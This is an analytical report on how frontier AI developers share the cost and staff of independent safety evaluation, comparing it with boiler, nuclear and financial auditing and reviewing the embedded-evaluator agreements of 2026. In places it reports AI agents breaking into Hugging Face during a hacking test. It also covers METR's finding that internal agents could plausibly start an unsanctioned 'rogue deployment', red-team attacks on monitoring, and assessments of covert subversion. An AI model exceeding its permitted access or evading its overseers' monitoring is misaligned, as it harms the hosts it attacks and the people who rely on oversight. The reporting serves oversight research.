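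Listed companies each pay their own auditor and have no common fund, but they share audit capacity by hiring the same firms. An audit firm trains an accountant once and sends her to many clients. Because they all follow the same accounting rules, what she learns at one company helps her at the next. With thousands of clients, the firms can also afford specialists in subjects like insurance or mining. Large clients with offices in many countries tend to want a large firm, and four firms now audit most of the biggest listed companies.

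Brundage and colleagues find a similar pattern in product testing, where a handful of large organisations dominate. These spread the cost of laboratories, field engineers and accreditations over many kinds of product, while small newcomers survive by testing for unusual hazards. They add that buyers and retailers can persuade many manufacturers to test voluntarily, but that full participation has often required a legal mandate.

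The best-known failure in company auditing came at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting, so it risked losing substantial income if it challenged the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted such consulting and created a body to inspect auditors. That body has repeatedly found auditors neglecting details and ticking boxes. The later fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company, showed that auditors could still miss a great deal. Brundage and colleagues argue that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate deception, and that AI audits will repeat it unless they go much deeper.

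When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors at short notice. They could do so because the other firms knew the same accounting rules and had thousands of trained staff. If the AI evaluator METR closed, nobody could take over its work in the same way, because there are few comparable evaluators and each works under its own contracts.

### How frontier AI compares

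| | German boilers | US nuclear plants | Company accounts | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | Owners of 60,000 boilers by 1879 | Dozens of utilities | Thousands of listed companies | Perhaps five to ten developers |
| Stability of the standard | No common rules at first; later ones lasted years | Changes slowly, with operating experience | Detailed rules, revised gradually | Tests can become too easy within months |
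| Work reusable between customers | Training, instruments and methods; each boiler needs a visit | Expertise and lessons from incidents; each plant needs a visit | Training, methods and rules; each set of books needs checking | Nearly all of an automated test; little of an embedded investigation |
| Secrecy between competitors | Low | Low, among regional monopolies | High, but auditors have long-standing duties of confidentiality | Very high, with weaker professional rules |
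| Speed of product change | Years | Decades for the plant | New accounts every year or quarter | Weeks or months, sometimes during a test |
| Damage from a shared error | Usually one site at a time | One site, with possible effects far beyond it | Losses for investors in many companies | Several companies could release dangerous models at once |

The last row partly reflects how fast products spread. If Isambert had misunderstood a type of valve, he would have passed bad boilers in Baden, but they would have failed in different places over several years, giving his successors time to notice. An AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people soon after its release. Germany also had about twenty associations within ten years of the first, each with its own engineers, so one association's mistake would not necessarily have spread to the others. Five to ten AI developers will struggle to pay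 for twenty evaluators.

Stein and colleagues conclude instead that, with so few frontier developers, a public body could plausibly test every important model. In 2024 they estimated that this would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, though they call the figure a first, simplistic estimate. In the industries they studied, government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe and uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did most of the work where there were too many things for officials to check, as with radio devices or annual reports. The study covers only nine regimes and examines who does the auditing, not whether the arrangements work.

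### Are AI's economies of scale weaker or stronger?

One argument against expecting much from pooling is that AI evaluation has few customers and its methods quickly become outdated. A boiler association could spread the cost of training an engineer over thousands of boilers and several decades. An AI evaluator may build an expensive test suite, use it on five companies' models, and have to replace it the next year.

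Sharing can save developers most of the cost of a test even when there are only a few of them. Five developers splitting a hypothetical $20 million test suite would pay $4 million each, 80% less than each would pay alone. The small number of customers matters more for whether a test gets built at all. If the suite is worth only $1 million to each developer, five of them won't fund it, but a thousand companies that valued it equally could, at $20,000 each. A small market therefore limits how many tests and evaluators can exist, though there is still good reason to share them.

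It also makes the evaluator more dependent on each customer. An evaluator with five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its income if one left, while an audit firm with a thousand equal clients would lose 0.1%. Every client in frontier AI is large, and Brundage and colleagues attribute part of what went wrong at Enron and Wirecard to auditors' reliance on a few large clients.

Evaluation costs more because its methods go out of date. If five developers each release four models a year, a $20 million test suite that lasts one year costs $1 million per model tested. If it lasted five years, it would cost $200,000 per model. This is no reason to avoid pooling, because companies working alone would have to replace their suites just as often. But ageing is a particular problem for a pool because its members take time to agree on new tests. German boiler inspectors could go fifteen years without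 a common standard because boilers changed little between 1866 and 1880. METR, however, described its January 2026 task suite as nearly saturated within weeks. If a pool of rival developers needed a year to approve each new suite, it would be buying tests that were already out of date. It would do better to agree on a budget and let the evaluator choose the tests.

Tests that have become too easy for the best models can also still show when a smaller developer's model reaches a dangerous level of ability, provided the questions have stayed secret. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that what evaluators learn about mitigations at the frontier can help them when less capable models later pose the same risks. Reusing tests and lessons in this way would give evaluators customers beyond the frontier developers.

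The opposite argument is that AI evaluation has unusually strong economies of scale, because general-purpose models can all be given the same tests, whereas a laboratory that tests toys and radios needs different equipment for each. Isambert had to travel to every boiler, and his hundredth visit took about as long as his tenth, but an evaluator can run one set of hacking tasks on several companies' models at the same time. The dangers are also much the same across companies, since any sufficiently capable general-purpose model might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

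This is right about automated capability tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Stein and colleagues likewise regard benchmarks as more standardised and less time-consuming than other AI audits. Even here, though, the work is less uniform than it sounds. Brundage and colleagues list some of the things that go wrong:

- New reasoning settings break an evaluator's assumptions without warning.
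- Some faults in a company's interface appear only after hours of testing.
- An overloaded provider may quietly substitute a weaker version of the model.
- A developer may update the model halfway through and make the earlier results invalid.

AI evaluators have to establish which system they tested, and must do so separately for each company, whereas boiler inspectors could assume that the boiler stayed the same throughout an inspection.

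Testing a model's safeguards by attacking them benefits much less from scale. The closest comparison is penetration testing, in which a company pays outsiders to break into its computer systems. Penetration testers share written standards and reuse many techniques, but they have to search each network afresh because each has its own weaknesses. AI companies' filters and monitors also differ. An attack that works on one model is worth trying on another, but if it fails there, that does not show the second model is safe. Stein and colleagues assume that up to a dozen auditors may be needed to gather evidence on a single threat. Scarce experts are the main thing to share in this kind of testing, and the sceptical argument applies better to it because there are few customers and developers keep changing their defences.

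Neither argument fits audits of company practice very well. These audits still have few customers, but their methods age slowly, because a sensible rule about who may stop a release does not become obsolete when a new model comes out. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest only periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance. Many auditors could come from existing compliance professions, and they can use the same criteria and interview questions at each company, but they still have to read each company's records and talk to its staff. The costs seem closer to those of company auditing than to those of running a benchmark, though there are only a few clients instead of thousands.

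Embedded evaluation has the weakest economies of scale of any kind of evaluation, but INPO's experience suggests that it may still be worth sharing. Pooling gave the utilities inspectors who had seen many other plants and could tell when something was unusual. It did not make inspections much cheaper, because INPO's teams, like embedded evaluators, have to work on site and can't reuse one plant's findings at the next. AI developers could gain the same benefit from a shared team of embedded evaluators, but they would have to let people who know their rivals' secrets work inside their offices, which is more than the utilities had to accept in 1979.

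## The voluntary arrangements of 2023 to 2026

AI developers have mostly let outsiders examine their models through separate agreements. METR's list of its own risk assessments starts in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, and had 22 entries by September 2026. METR did three of them, all on Chinese models, without the developer's involvement. Of the other 19, 18 concerned only OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The remaining one was METR's pilot in early 2026, which also included Google and Meta. Companies and governments have tried several other broader arrangements since 2023, which differ greatly in what, if anything, they share.

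### A fund, a set of promises and a test-once scheme

The companies began by pooling money. In October 2023 the four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million to start. It gives grants to outside researchers, mainly to develop better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, but each company still arranges the evaluation of its own models. The fund is also small. METR alone raised commitments of about seven times as much in six months of 2026.

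At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Many published a framework, and METR has compared twelve such policies. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses risks and advises the company's leaders, and a Safety and Security Committee of its board, formed in May 2024. Under OpenAI's 2026 agreements, outside evaluators can take complaints to that committee. Each signatory carried out the Seoul commitments alone, and nothing in them required the companies to share evaluators, tests or costs.

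In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that a developer could have its model tested once and then choose to send the results to AI safety institutes around the world. Smaller developers could also take part, whereas the institute had previously tested only for large ones. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure and would still fall short of demand. The institute and Scale planned to write the criteria together, and the announcement mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding. These are useful to measure, but they differ from the dangerous capabilities that worry governments most.

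The scheme seems to have achieved little, and there is no public sign that any developer's results reached an institute through Scale. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. After that, any other developer using the scheme would have been submitting its model to a company nearly half-owned by a competitor.

### METR's four-company pilot

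METR's pilot went much further. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

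Besides access to its best internal models, each company gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also drew on incidents of misbehaviour that companies had reported to it privately. The companies stated that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, a claim that an outside evaluator can't easily check. The claim matters because monitoring systems examine that reasoning for signs of trouble.

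Anthropic contributed more than the other three companies. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. An Anthropic employee had initiated this exercise as a separate collaboration, and METR added its findings to the report. The other companies hosted nothing similar for the pilot, so some of the best evidence for a conclusion about all four companies came from Anthropic alone.

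METR could reuse much of its work across the four companies, including its benchmarks and its open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also organised the evidence from every company under the headings of means, motive and opportunity. Some of the negotiating work was also shared. Neal & Leroy (2026), METR's law firm, advised it on how to structure and negotiate the agreements, and a second round could start from the terms of those agreements. METR still had to write a separate private report for each company.

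The companies had some control over what the public read, though less than usual. METR first sent each company its private report, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report without needing any company's approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval for the whole text.

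METR acknowledges the weaknesses of this process. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving its disclosures, so readers can't tell whether others joined besides the four named participants. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but METR's report doesn't show which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring.

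METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, so its donors funded the work, and the companies supplied access and tokens. The companies' staff also spent a good deal of time on the process, which had no template. The pilot pooled evaluators, tests and some findings, but no money from developers. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. For this kind of risk, METR considers regular reviews of a whole company more promising than reviews of one model at release.

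### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators initially had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even so, the investigation gave the public its first outside account of the incident and showed that a developer could open its offices to evaluators at short notice.

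On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Such checks support a slowdown because a company is unlikely to slow down in response to a rival's promise unless somebody can check that the rival is keeping it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match the commitment and spoke of "employee-like access".

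Other executives were supportive but less specific. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedding evaluators. Its signatories ask every frontier developer to embed evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Nadella also cautioned that a handful of entities should not control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

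The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The Accord includes more companies than the two pledges but commits them to less, because a company can hire an outside auditor without giving the auditor anything like an employee's access.

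None of these commitments pools evaluation capacity. Amodei and Altman each spoke only for his own company, and each signatory of the Accord can hire its own auditor.

Meanwhile, people outside the companies had begun to suggest what embedding should involve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 21 September paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating disputes. It proposes that evaluators start with three subjects: how well a developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether the developer's models are aligned (pursue the aims the developer intended). OpenAI published its own preferences at about the same time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include four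 priority areas and seven principles, one of which would give the company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Apollo warned that the approach might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a developer's decisions.

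### The agreements with Accenture and OpenAI's four assessors

Anthropic announced the first agreement on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge. The evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area".

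Anthropic's share of the investment comes to $200 million a year, which would pay about 400 people at METR's highest advertised salary, several times the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. The investment must therefore cover much more than a team to evaluate Anthropic's models, or the companies must expect to spend most of it on something other than staff. The companies expect to invest this amount but have not made a binding commitment, and the announcement gives no method for counting it.

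Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Accenture is also an important Anthropic customer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR had staff at Anthropic by October.

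OpenAI's agreements came on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The agreements' terms differ considerably between assessors.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Duration | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
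| Accenture (at Anthropic) | Tests of models and safeguards; alignment assessments | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | Anthropic pays | No reporting standard when announced |
| Apollo Research (at OpenAI) | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Unclear | Two reports, after redaction |
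| Goodfire (at OpenAI) | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Unclear | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR (at OpenAI) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | METR accepts none for risk assessments | Findings, after redaction |
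| Transluce (at OpenAI) | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended | None; OpenAI covers computing | Report on released models only, after redaction |

Apollo has the most time of any OpenAI assessor with a published schedule. A team of six will work inside the company for four months, or about 500 person-days if all six are there full time. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had at most 18 person-days. The assessment's design is close to the one in Apollo's own principles. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

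In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the agreed assessment is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. It will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not settled its scope.

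Of GovAI's three subjects, the OpenAI agreements mostly cover alignment and, to some extent, monitoring. None of the four focuses on security controls and permissions for internal agents, although the Hugging Face incident was partly a failure of such controls. The published schedules also fall well short of continuous assessment, though six weeks is a large improvement on the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

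OpenAI's terms are most restrictive on publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. If the worst problem they find is in an internal model, the Safety and Security Committee will read about it in the unredacted report, but the public will not. METR's pilot had looser publication terms. METR published conclusions about the internal agents of all four companies, including OpenAI, in a report that none of them could veto.

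Apollo works under a different restriction. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can publish it. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but also gives the company considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

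The evaluators secured some protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control apart from the restrictions above, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go directly to the committee. Readers will at least see roughly where the gaps are, which they often could not with METR's pilot.

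All five agreements are bilateral contracts. OpenAI's programme is not pooling, because its four evaluators all serve the same developer. Some sharing does happen, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and can take its methods from one to the other. Accenture may do the same. Its agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will work with other developers "in similar capacities". The developers would then share capacity by hiring the same firm, as listed companies do. Anthropic would also have helped to pay for training and tools that its rivals could use.

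### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics objected within a day that OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, details the objection in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx argues that ordinary employees are valuable because they tell an evaluator what it has missed.

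Several former employees agree with her. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during a collaboration with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. When he asked colleagues why there were negotiations at all, given Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

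These critics are not neutral. The former employees have a grievance, and Mother Jones, which makes similar complaints, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But their main factual claims rest on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published. Transluce, which signed its agreement voluntarily and speaks well of it, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

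OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list from OpenAI's announcement that includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, which few outside evaluators have seen.

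OpenAI and Korbak partly disagree about what access is for. OpenAI gives each assessor what it needs to answer an agreed question. This limits the number of secrets at risk, and an evaluator studying alignment tests has no obvious need for the sales team's messages. Korbak thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's general access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". With general access, an evaluator can follow an unexpected clue into another part of the company without asking permission. Transluce, which has a fixed scope, can ask to follow such a clue, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it.

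OpenAI's point about standards is true, and Anthropic made the same point when it announced its agreement with Accenture. It explains why the terms vary so much. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about Altman's pledge of 12 September, because the critics are using the standard that he chose. The programme's first phase does not meet that pledge, which OpenAI's announcement does not mention. The announcement cites the White House Accord, under which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI can reasonably claim to be keeping that commitment, and thezvi considers it plausible that the programme meets it.

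After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to do about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. thezvi and Nathan Calvin, who have both criticized the terms, consider the current projects worthwhile if they lead to something larger.

It is also too early to say that Anthropic has done better in every respect. Its announcement promises access comparable to an employee's and says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. None of OpenAI's four assessors will do that, as thezvi points out. But the work Anthropic lists for Accenture is mainly testing, and many details were still undecided in September. Transluce's account of its own agreement is much more specific about staff approval, redaction and appeals.

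### Other developers

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable embedded agreements by December 2026. They may have made some privately, and three of them signed the White House Accord, so more announcements would not be surprising.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure computing to run an evaluator's private test on a private model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google cannot see the evaluator's questions, and the secure computation took just over a minute for one confidential biosecurity benchmark. The DeepMind researchers expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where the questions are sensitive.

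The pilot's method could make pooling easier, because an evaluator could use one test suite at several companies without showing any of them the questions. The pilot itself did not pool anything between developers. The method does not help with embedded work, where evaluators need to read documents and talk to staff.

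## Why developers may not share capacity voluntarily

No common fund paid for the embedded agreements of 2026, even though several developers wanted similar work from the same few evaluators. Part of the reason may be free riding, in which a company believes that everyone would gain from pooling but prefers to let the others pay.

### The contribution problem

Suppose an evaluator asks five developers for $10 million each, and every $10 million it receives is worth $4 million to each of the five, no matter who paid. The benefit might come from published findings about weaknesses that all their models share, or from a lower risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry. Each contribution is then worth $20 million to the five developers together, but only $4 million to the one that paid the $10 million.

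| Other companies contributing | Net result if this company contributes | Net result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$6 million | $0 |
| 1 | −$2 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $6 million | $12 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $16 million |

Contributing costs the company $6 million in every row. Yet each company gains $10 million if all five contribute and nothing if all refuse. The same problem arises whenever a contribution costs more than it is worth to the contributor but less than it is worth to the group.

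A developer that values evaluation enough would pay for some of it alone. If a contribution were worth $12 million to one of the five, that company would gain $2 million by contributing even if nobody joined it. Anthropic may be in roughly this position, since it expects to invest $1 billion in capacity that Accenture can also use for rivals. But a lone payer would stop once further spending cost more than it was worth to that company. If a second contribution were worth only $8 million to the company, it would not make one, although the group as a whole would gain $14 million. The lone payer would also decide what to test, and its rivals might not trust the results.

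Repeated dealings can help too. Suppose all five contribute every year until somebody refuses, after which nobody contributes again. Refusing brings $16 million once, while cooperating brings $10 million every year. If δ is what a dollar next year is worth today, including the chance that the arrangement lasts that long, cooperation pays when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 16,

so δ must be at least 0.375. Most companies would normally clear that easily. But a company that sees a 70% chance of the race being decided within a year has a δ of 0.3 at most, and would do better to take the $16 million.

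The threat to stop contributing isn't very believable either. If one company refuses to contribute, the other four still gain $6 million each by continuing, so they probably will, and the refuser will gain $16 million every year. A group of three is more stable. If one left, the other two would lose money by continuing and would stop, so each has a reason to stay. But the three would gain only $2 million each while the two outside gained $12 million each, and the evaluator would receive $30 million instead of $50 million. This also assumes that companies can see who has contributed, which is easy with money and much harder with staff time or access.

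A third remedy is a contract that takes effect only if all five companies sign. A company that refuses then gets nothing instead of $16 million. A company gains $10 million by signing if the other four have signed, and loses nothing by signing if another has refused.

One reluctant company can block the contract. If the fifth developer valued each contribution at only $1 million, it would lose $5 million by signing. The others could pay it to join, but then every company would have a reason to pretend to be reluctant. They could also go ahead without it, but a company that expects them to do so will refuse to sign even if it values evaluation as much as they do. The contract also does not bind a sixth developer that never joined the negotiations, reads the published findings, and releases its models on its own schedule.

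Money may not be the main obstacle, because a $6 million loss would be small for a company that expects to invest $1 billion in evaluation. The same incentives matter much more for harms that developers can't split among themselves, especially lost time and exposed secrets.

### Delay and competition

Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million a week. Holding it back for a 20-business-day evaluation would postpone $200 million of revenue, and some customers would stay with a rival that released first. If every developer in a sharing arrangement waited equally long, the delay would put them at a disadvantage only against developers outside it.

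Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this sort of competition can produce a race to the bottom on safety, even if nobody intends it. Some companies' own rules account for this pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks included a clause allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

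OpenAI was not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across the whole industry. Most also used phrases like "may consider" about important steps such as pausing development. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores. The study graded only written frameworks, though, and companies may do more or less in practice.

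Anthropic, the highest scorer, later changed one of its main commitments, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage severe risks. A rewritten version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters most when the race is close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue.

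Dario Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down together fits Anthropic's account, because it suggests that the company objected to slowing down alone. But Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause also shows that a company may abandon a voluntary promise once keeping it hurts the business. Members of a voluntary evaluation pool would be most tempted to leave when a rival had just caught up and a test was delaying their next release. The temptation would be weaker if evaluators worked with developers during development and didn't delay releases. Anthropic took on embedded evaluators in the same year that it dropped its pledge.

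### Leaks and the dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal from a developer's staff, and a shared evaluator also works for that developer's rivals, so companies must decide how freely their employees may talk to it. A dispute at OpenAI showed that such decisions can go badly wrong even when the company invited the evaluator.

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted ways with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

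OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

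The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

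Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment to NPR, but either account would make sharing harder. If OpenAI is right, even people who understood the risks of outside collaboration mishandled sensitive material, which gives other developers reason to restrict what they tell evaluators. If the researchers are right, an employee who helps an evaluator too readily may lose their job, and colleagues will be less forthcoming.

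The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and specify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Clear rules would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals, because employees could then show that they had followed them. Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It didn't, and in November it announced METR as one of four assessors, though with a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

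OpenAI's protocols for those assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. If a cooling-off period stops an evaluator from going straight to a rival, it protects secrets but makes pooling harder. An evaluator who spent four months at each of three companies, with four months off after each visit, would need two years instead of one year to complete the three assessments.

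### Future access as leverage

Developers can also refuse or reduce an evaluator's future access without breaking a contract. They can let an agreement expire or offer a shorter one next time, and outsiders may mistake this for ordinary scheduling. Several of OpenAI's arrangements leave it free to do this. Transluce's longer follow-up is only an intention, and METR's second assessment depends on both sides agreeing on its scope.

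An evaluator therefore risks losing future visits if it publishes an embarrassing finding. Suppose it hopes to make five more visits, and publishing would raise its chance of losing them all from 10% to 40%. On average, it would lose one and a half visits by publishing, each of which might reveal something more important. It could reasonably soften its wording without anyone at the company asking it to. METR attributed some of the omissions in its four-company pilot partly to its need for good working relationships.

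Developers' leverage doesn't always keep serious findings from being published. In its November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic allowed these findings to be published but redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check the last claim. The conclusions also match what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying themselves, as thezvi points out, so this case is a weaker test than a report that contradicted the company would have been.

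A common fund would stop a developer from controlling the evaluator's income, but the developer could still deny the evaluator access to its models. Members could agree that any company that shut out the shared evaluator would lose the pool's tests and confidential findings. But they might not enforce this against a large member, because expelling a contributor raises costs for the others, by $4 million each in the earlier example.

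### Antitrust law

American competition law gives developers another reason to keep their arrangements separate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Federal and state authorities can sue, as can private parties, who may recover three times their losses.

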